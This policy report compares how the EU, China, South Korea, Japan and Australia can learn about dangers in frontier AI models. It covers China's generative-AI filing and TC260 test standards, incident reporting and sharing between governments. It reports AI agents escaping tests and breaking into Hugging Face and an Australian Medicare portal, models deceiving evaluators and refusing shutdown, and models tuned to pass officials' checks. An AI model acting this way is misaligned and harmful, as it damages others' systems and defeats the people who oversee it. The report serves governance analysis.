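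For Europe, the greatest obstacle is that most frontier developers are American. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, because the US government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad (Boursorama, *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*). An EU official admitted that this could happen again (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). A developer could have to choose between a European fine for withholding its weights and an American penalty for exporting them. Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and he would be unlikely to welcome European inspections of their offices in the US.

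Testing the model on the developer's own machines in the United States would avoid moving the weights. The implementing regulation seems broad enough to allow this, but the US government could still forbid the access. American inspectors would not face this conflict. They could share urgent findings with allied governments, but those governments would then depend on the US government choosing to do so.

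## China's algorithm registry and generative AI filing

Chinese officials can test a chatbot before its public release and keep it offline until they are satisfied. American and British testing bodies have no such power. The Chinese tests mainly concern what a chatbot tells its users, so officials may learn a lot about its political answers but very little about whether it could contribute to a catastrophe.

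### A registry and a stricter filing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs two systems that are easy to confuse. The older one, the algorithm registry, has covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and search results, since March 2022. In January 2023 new rules extended it to "deep synthesis", meaning artificial text, images, voices and video. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the recommendation rules to Toutiao, a news app whose feed threatened the Communist Party's control over which stories people saw, and the deep-synthesis rules to a craze for face-swap videos. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) uses the registry's user manual to study how the state approaches the largest internet companies' algorithms.

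The newer system is the filing of generative AI services, under Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023. The Measures only required providers to carry out a security assessment and use the existing registry, but the CAC built a separate and much more demanding procedure. The best public account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024.

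| | Algorithm registry | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation and deep-synthesis algorithms | Generative AI services open to the public |
| Timing | Within 10 working days after the service starts | Before launch |
| Testing by officials | Little or none; largely a formality | Several rounds if necessary |
| Where the results appear | The registry's website | Provincial notices and a national list |

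### Which services have to file

Both systems apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". Rules from 2018 apply this phrase to forums, chat groups, livestreams and other services that let people express opinions or organise. Officials generally take it to include any chatbot or image generator that the public can use.

This trigger does not depend on training compute or dangerous capability, so a small company with a weak but popular chatbot has to file, while a laboratory with a far more powerful model may not have to.

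Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer would therefore not have to file an internal research model like the one behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack. Services offered only abroad are also exempt. It is less clear whether products sold only to businesses are exempt, since insiders told Bit Wise that officials had asked for filings for some of them.

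The exemption also limits the CAC's power to demand information. Under Article 19, providers must cooperate with inspections and explain the sources, size and types of their training data, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. This information is useful, but officials can demand it only from providers that the Measures cover.

### From documents to approval

Suppose a company in Beijing wants to launch a chatbot built on its own new model. Bit Wise's account suggests that the process would go roughly like this:

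1. The company registers its algorithm in the older registry.
2. It sends the CAC's provincial office a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates test accounts, and officials or an outside agency use them to question the model. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company fine-tunes the model and the officials test it again.
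4. The national CAC accepts the filing, and the company can launch.

Bit Wise's sources disagreed on some details, including whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only forward the documents. They also said the procedure kept changing. Contact with officials appears to continue after launch, much as it does for social media companies.

Scholars disagree on whether this process is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang describes firms that merely register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan. A company cannot formally fail, but it can spend a long time adjusting its model and trying again with no product to sell, which probably worries it more than a fine would.

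Officials using the test accounts question a finished chatbot, so they see only what its safeguards let through. Nothing in Bit Wise's description suggests that they also get a version without safeguards.

A company that builds an application on somebody else's filed model goes through a lighter process. It registers with the local CAC office, and once the application is online it must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

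### What the public can see

The government publishes the names of services that have completed the process, but not their self-assessments or test results. It doesn't publish failed or abandoned attempts either.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest totals. The earlier figures in the table come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

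| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Beijing had 325 of the filings by 28 October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures are not counts of models or companies. Baidu, for instance, made separate entries in the older registry for the consumer and business versions of its ERNIE model.

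The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, or about three per working day. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024, when there were fewer than 200 filings in total, that the agency was already struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the thorough process for high-risk models. This change would help with catastrophic risk only if "high-risk" were defined by dangerous capabilities rather than audience size.

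### The standard behind the assessment

TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, wrote the detailed requirements. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also called TC260-003, covers training data, the model's answers and the provider's safety measures. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* describes it as a supporting document for the Interim Measures.

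TC260-003 lists 31 risks under five headings:

- violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state (8 risks);
- discrimination (9);
- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets (5);
- violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy (7);
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services such as medicine (2).

A provider must avoid any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful. It must also write banks of test questions, take random samples and reach these pass rates:

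| Check | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
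| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last check stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question about China's political system or history.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654—2025, succeeded the document in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it isn't formally binding, but a company that needs the CAC's approval still has a strong reason to follow it.

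### What a reviewer learns from a filing

TC260-003 requires a question bank with at least 50 questions on each of the eight political risks, or 400 in all. A reviewer can check how the chatbot answers hundreds of questions about subversion, separatism and the country's image, compare the results with the list of blocked keywords, and try new questions through a test account. This probably gives the Chinese government a more detailed view of a model's political answers than any other government gets.

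Biological weapons, hacking and loss of control are not among the 31 risks. A provider's terrorism questions might include one about making a pathogen, but 50 questions about extremist propaganda could satisfy the requirement. TC260-003 advises providers to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

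The pass rates also suit political content better than catastrophic risk, because a censor can tolerate an occasional bad answer, but one good set of instructions for a pathogen could be enough for a disaster. A model can answer 5 per cent of the questions it should refuse and still pass. If the same rate applied to questions about weapons, an attacker who tried 14 independently worded requests would have an even chance of getting at least one answer.

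Sampling the training data has a similar weakness. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 billion documents, of which 10,000 describe dangerous work with viruses. A person who read 4,000 documents chosen at random would have about a 1 in 250 chance of seeing any of them. Software that screened a tenth of the data would process about 1,000 of them but might not flag any, because the keyword list has to cover only the political and discrimination risks and need not include the names of viruses.

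| What a reviewer might want to know | What the filing offers |
|---|---|
| Will the chatbot criticise the Communist Party? | Test results, blocked keywords and direct questioning |
| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | Nothing specific, unless the provider or an official thinks to ask |
| Could it break into a network by itself? | Very little; a chat account doesn't show what an agent can do with tools |
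| Does it deceive its developer or evade monitoring? | Nothing; officials would need the developer's logs |
| Does the company have a more dangerous model inside? | Nothing |

### Official concern about catastrophe

Chinese policy documents cover catastrophic risk much more fully than the filing requirements do. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, has more on open models, catastrophic risk and loss of control than the 2024 edition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework is not binding but could preview future standards and perhaps regulations.

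Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A commentary in the Korean press, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, reports that the framework discusses models that deceived evaluators and refused to shut down, and recommends that companies give each AI agent its own identity, limit its permissions and have a human approve high-risk actions. The commentary adds that the framework lists threats to the state's ideology and treats other countries' export controls as a safety risk.

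President Xi Jinping mentioned AI "loss of control" in a public speech in July 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* described this as new, but said it was unclear whether he meant the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do. In September, China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety.

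Binding law has moved more slowly. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new AI clause that supports research and calls for stronger risk monitoring, but it gives developers no new duties, as AI Safety in China explains. The main new binding rules of 2026 concern chatbots that imitate human companions, and they include a ban on AI partners for minors. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260 has also studied AI agents and proposed eight standards, including one for testing agents' security. If the CAC required that kind of test in a filing, officials would learn much more about cyber risk.

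### Incident reports and export registration

Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within one hour and most other network operators to do so within four, according to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter*. The reporting measures set no penalties themselves, but other laws do, and the penalties are heavier when concealing an incident leads to serious consequences.

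These rules were written for ordinary network security, so they cover some AI incidents better than others. If agents broke into a Chinese version of Hugging Face, the victim might have to tell the provincial authorities within four hours of noticing. The developer might also have to report if the agents had taken over part of its own network, as OpenAI's agents did with the software store before the attack. But the duty to report depends on the incident's severity, so an escape that did little damage might not qualify. An agent that deceived its developer without disrupting any network would probably not count as a cyber incident.

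A newer channel reaches models that the filing system can miss. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered with the state before releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. MiniMax said its registration with the Ministry of Commerce covered some "upcoming" models, so at least one ministry knew of models before release. A week earlier, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters.

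The export rules are meant to keep valuable technology in China. Officials could use the same registration to ask whether a model was safe to release openly, but there is no public evidence that they do.

### State-linked laboratories and voluntary disclosure

Several state-linked bodies have the expertise to look for catastrophic risks. AI Safety in China lists the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the national cyber emergency team CNCERT, a police research institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) among the leaders of TC260's work on AI safety. In February 2025 China also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), describes itself as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad.

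Some of their tests go well beyond the filing requirements. One state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. The think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. CAICT invites companies to register for its safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer with a worrying model can choose not to register.

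Chinese developers have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, 17 companies signed safety commitments that included testing their models for dangers. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for managing frontier risks.

The clearest case of voluntary disclosure came in August 2026, when the developer Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai said it would therefore delay publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks gives defenders little time to prepare for a release that cannot be undone once people have downloaded the weights. Z.ai had a commercial reason to mention this ability, so its announcement gives little indication of whether it would disclose that a model had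 escaped its control.

Open weights also let outsiders test many Chinese models after release. Concordia AI launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July 2026 and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

### Informal access

The Chinese state can learn about a company without relying on AI rules. Many companies have Communist Party organisations among their staff. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support intelligence work. In 2021 a fund linked to the CAC took a 1 per cent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director. Officials could use channels like these to ask about an internal model that no filing covers.

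Very little is documented about how officials use these ties to learn about frontier models. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports a rare example of close contact, in which the government consulted leading companies for months before publishing the export proposal. Those consultations concerned the wording of a policy, not dangerous test results. There is no public case of Chinese officials learning of a catastrophic danger through a party committee or a state shareholder.

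The state may see more than the filings, but it may not see everything. Even when officials have access, a manager who expects them to punish bad news may hide it from them and from the party committee. China has no legal protection designed for an AI engineer who wants to bypass that manager.

### A strong power used mostly on speech

China arguably has the strongest compulsory view into released AI services. Chinese officials examine a service before launch, put their own questions to it and can require changes. The European Commission can demand deeper access to a model, including its weights, but it has to justify each evaluation and has barely begun to use its powers, while officials in California mostly read summaries.

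The opposing view is that China examines models closely, but for the wrong risks. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to China's idea of AI safety, and that parts of that idea are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The filing requirements support this view. If a channel has almost no chance of detecting biological danger, its approval barely changes the probability that a model is dangerous. In the earlier example, where 5 per cent of models were dangerous, about 5 per cent of the approved ones would be too.

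The second view is closer to the truth for now, but China could change what the filing covers faster than most countries could pass a testing law. TC260 could add a bank of questions on biology and hacking, and the CAC could ask for a version of each model without safeguards, since it already has the power to withhold approval from companies that refuse. The CAC would also have to change how it tests, because a company that can keep fine-tuning its model until officials are satisfied may teach the model to pass their questions without removing the dangerous ability.

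Better questions would still not cover models that a company keeps in-house. To cover such models, the government would have to narrow the exemption for research and internal use, which would burden the laboratories it is counting on to compete with the United States.

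## Countries that host few or no frontier developers

Most governments have no frontier developer within their borders. The engineers, computers and records are abroad, where these governments' inspectors have no authority. A country can still be harmed by a model it had no part in developing, as Australia was when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal.

### Four levers

A government in this position has four ways to get information:

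- Market access: it lets a company sell services or run data centres in the country only if the company provides information.
- A local representative: it makes a foreign company appoint someone in the country to answer to the authorities.
- Harm on its territory: its police, regulators and courts investigate damage to local computers, wherever the agent came from.
- Allied information: a friendly government that knows of a danger passes on a warning.

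Control over market access gives a large country the most leverage, because a developer loses little revenue by giup a small country's customers. It gives little leverage over models that the company never sells. Officials can question and fine a local representative, but that person knows only what head office tells them. When harm occurs on its territory, a government has evidence that the developer doesn't control, but only after the event and only if someone notices, which Services Australia did not.

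South Korea, Japan and Australia have chosen different combinations of these levers:

| | South Korea | Japan | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace | In force since 2025 | Announced in November 2026; no bill published |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP that meet two further conditions | Businesses that develop or use AI | "Frontier AI companies", not yet defined |
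| What the government should receive | Results of safety work | Cooperation with its inquiries | Rapid incident reports and independent evaluations |
| Penalty | Up to 30 million won | None | "Significant", but not yet set |

### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes safety duties on developers of very large models. According to the US International Trade Administration, the criteria are training compute above 10^26 FLOP, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the draft rules require these developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, manage incidents, and submit the results to the ministry.

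In practice the duties may cover no model. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that when the act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. But xAI's Grok 3 had passed 10^26 operations almost a year earlier. Either the government thought such models failed one of the other conditions, or it lacked reliable compute figures, which many developers don't publish. The condition about fundamental rights could also exclude a research model that the public doesn't use.

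The rule on local representatives applies much more widely. A foreign company needs a representative if it has global revenue of at least one trillion won ($681 million), Korean sales of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google met these criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says the representative is legally responsible for answering the government's inquiries and for safety reports.

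The science minister can investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which is 0.003 per cent of a one-trillion-won turnover. The EU's maximum fine for withholding information is 3 per cent of turnover. A developer that fails to submit its safety results appears to risk a fine only if it ignores a corrective order. Cooley also describes a ministry power to suspend services that threaten safety. That is a far stronger threat, but it has no effect on a model that is not offered as a service in Korea.

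The Korean government promised a grace period of at least one year without investigations or sanctions. So if a Korean official had suspected in July 2026 that a foreign developer's agents were escaping from tests, the ministry would have had to rely on persuasion.

The act may change soon. South Korea's national AI strategy committee decided in November to amend the act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee also plans a separate law for defence and national security, which the act excludes. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, argued that month that the act leaves unclear who owes which duties and lacks adequate procedures for when an AI system acts on its own and causes harm (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

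### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires businesses to cooperate with the government's AI policies. It also directs the government to gather information, analyse cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance based on what it finds. A company that refuses to answer the government's questions may attract bad publicity but faces no fine under the act.

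This approach suits harms that people can already see. In January 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people. The images were public, so officials knew what to ask about. They would have no such public evidence if a model deceived its developer in a test abroad. There is no publicly known case of Japan using the act to obtain test results for an unreleased model.

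One advantage of Japan's approach over a compute threshold is that officials can question any company without first proving that its model is large enough. But they depend entirely on the developer to be candid about its worst findings.

### What Australia has announced

In 2025 Australia chose to rely on its existing laws, but the Medicare breach changed the government's mind about frontier models. On 10 November 2026 ministers announced in a joint statement "strong mandatory safety and security protections" for all frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, as quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

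The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

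None of this is law yet, and the announcement came without a bill. It did not define a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly". A new regulator would enforce the duties, while the country's AI Safety Institute would assess the models. In July, the government had already said in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* that it expected to legislate its wider AI standards early in 2027.

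HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, says that OpenAI's agent broke no current Australian law. It also says that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so whether the agent broke the law may never have been properly tested. A government review proposed a new offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Information Age reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release the full review, apparently for national security reasons.

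The words "companies that wish to operate in Australia" could matter more than any threshold. The Medicare agent was internal, so a duty on products sold in Australia might not have covered it. A duty on the company could cover every model OpenAI runs, anywhere in the world, as a condition of doing business in Australia. The bill will have to make this explicit, or a developer will argue that the duty does not apply to its research in California.

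According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), a parliamentary committee went further in October and proposed that developers should have to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney, so the condition could have some practical effect. But it would apply only to models trained in the country, and a developer with something to hide could train its models elsewhere.

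The committee's final report recommends embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It also recommends barring regulators from using information in mandatory reports to impose penalties, but letting them investigate by other means. NASA's reporting system gives pilots similar protection. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

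### What passes between governments

The committee suggested that laboratories training abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia, Japan and South Korea belong to this network, which governments launched in 2024. Its members have tested models together, but the first of these exercises used Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could already download. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* says that Britain's AISI uses the network to develop best practice. Shared methods help a small institute test models well, but they don't give it access to an unreleased model or the results of another institute's confidential tests.

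Pairs of governments have shared more. In June 2024 Anthropic said that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and passed the results to its American counterpart. Information about a specific model's risks therefore crossed a border, but it went to the developer's own government. Australia and the UK have since signed an agreement between their institutes. It is not publicly known whether the UK has used it to pass on results for a particular model.

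The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through their Hiroshima process. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a voluntary reporting framework based on it. Companies answer questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The answers describe general practices, so officials learn little from them about any one model. Because they are public, they also leave out anything a developer would tell only a government.

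At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Under this wording, each developer could decide whether to share those details with foreign governments. The summit was an early step towards the frameworks that laws now require, but it created no system for warning other countries about a model.

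The United States announced an AI incident channel with China in September 2026. The channel could help each government tell an accident from an attack, but neither is publicly known to have used it to report on a specific model. Other countries would learn of such a report only if the United States or China shared it.

Security agencies may share more in secret. In June 2026 the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, jointly warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), a summary by Australia's signals intelligence agency, describes the threat in general terms. The summary appeared three days after the Medicare breach, which apparently nobody had yet discovered.

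### Who could examine Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good test of these relationships, because its hacking ability gave every government a reason to want access.

The UK got the model early, and AISI tested it in the spring of 2026 under its voluntary agreement with Anthropic. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access because of American restrictions on distribution abroad. *종일 프런티어AI 공방* (이, 2026) reports that South Korea's deputy prime minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted to parliament on 23 October that the country still had no access.

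A foreign government could need permission from both Anthropic and Washington. The UK got access before the EU, even though the EU's market is far larger. The UK's respected testing body and existing relationship with the developer probably helped more than market size. South Korea's safety law was of little use here because it requires developers to submit results but does not give the ministry a right to test the model.

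Even a government that has access can lose it. Ha Jung-woo, a senior South Korean AI official, warned in August that export controls on the best models could return at any time, and cited a June American control on the later Mythos 5 (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks, vows push*). Bae told parliament that work on a Korean frontier model had begun in April because of Mythos. One lawmaker said the planned venture would have 16 trillion won (about 11 billion dollars) in capital, nearly a third of it from the state. The venture could eventually give the Korean government a frontier developer under its own jurisdiction, but the government would learn nothing from it about dangers inside foreign companies.

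### Relying on the developer's home government

There is a reasonable case for leaving most oversight to the country where a developer is based. That country's officials can visit the developer's offices and compel witnesses to testify. If they make the developer fix a dangerous model, people everywhere benefit, even if no other government hears of the problem. If twenty other countries repeated the same tests, they would also waste scarce experts' time and create twenty more places where someone could steal secrets.

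The Medicare breach is strong evidence against relying on this alone. OpenAI had recorded the breach at least 29 days before it notified Australia, and no American authority is known to have warned the Australian government in that time. American officials may not have known about the breach, since no federal law required OpenAI to tell them. HeadTopics reports that Australia's deputy prime minister met Sam Altman about a week before OpenAI sent its notice, so personal contact didn't help either.

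A home government can also learn of a danger and not tell its allies. In the earlier example with invented numbers, joint testing gave the home government an 81 per cent chance of hearing about a dangerous model. If it relayed only half of the reports it received, its ally would hear of a dangerous model about 40 per cent of the time. When the ally heard nothing, the probability of danger would be 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if every report were relayed. The ally would also find it hard to estimate how much its partner was withholding, because secrecy or a trade dispute could change the amount from month to month.

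The best remedy for Australia is a direct duty on developers to warn any country whose systems their models have entered. With a 72-hour deadline running from 12 August, OpenAI's notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before it arrived. OpenAI would still have taken weeks to find the breach, so Australia would still need the independent evaluations it has proposed, or an ally willing to share its own evaluations. It would also need a contact point monitored around the clock.
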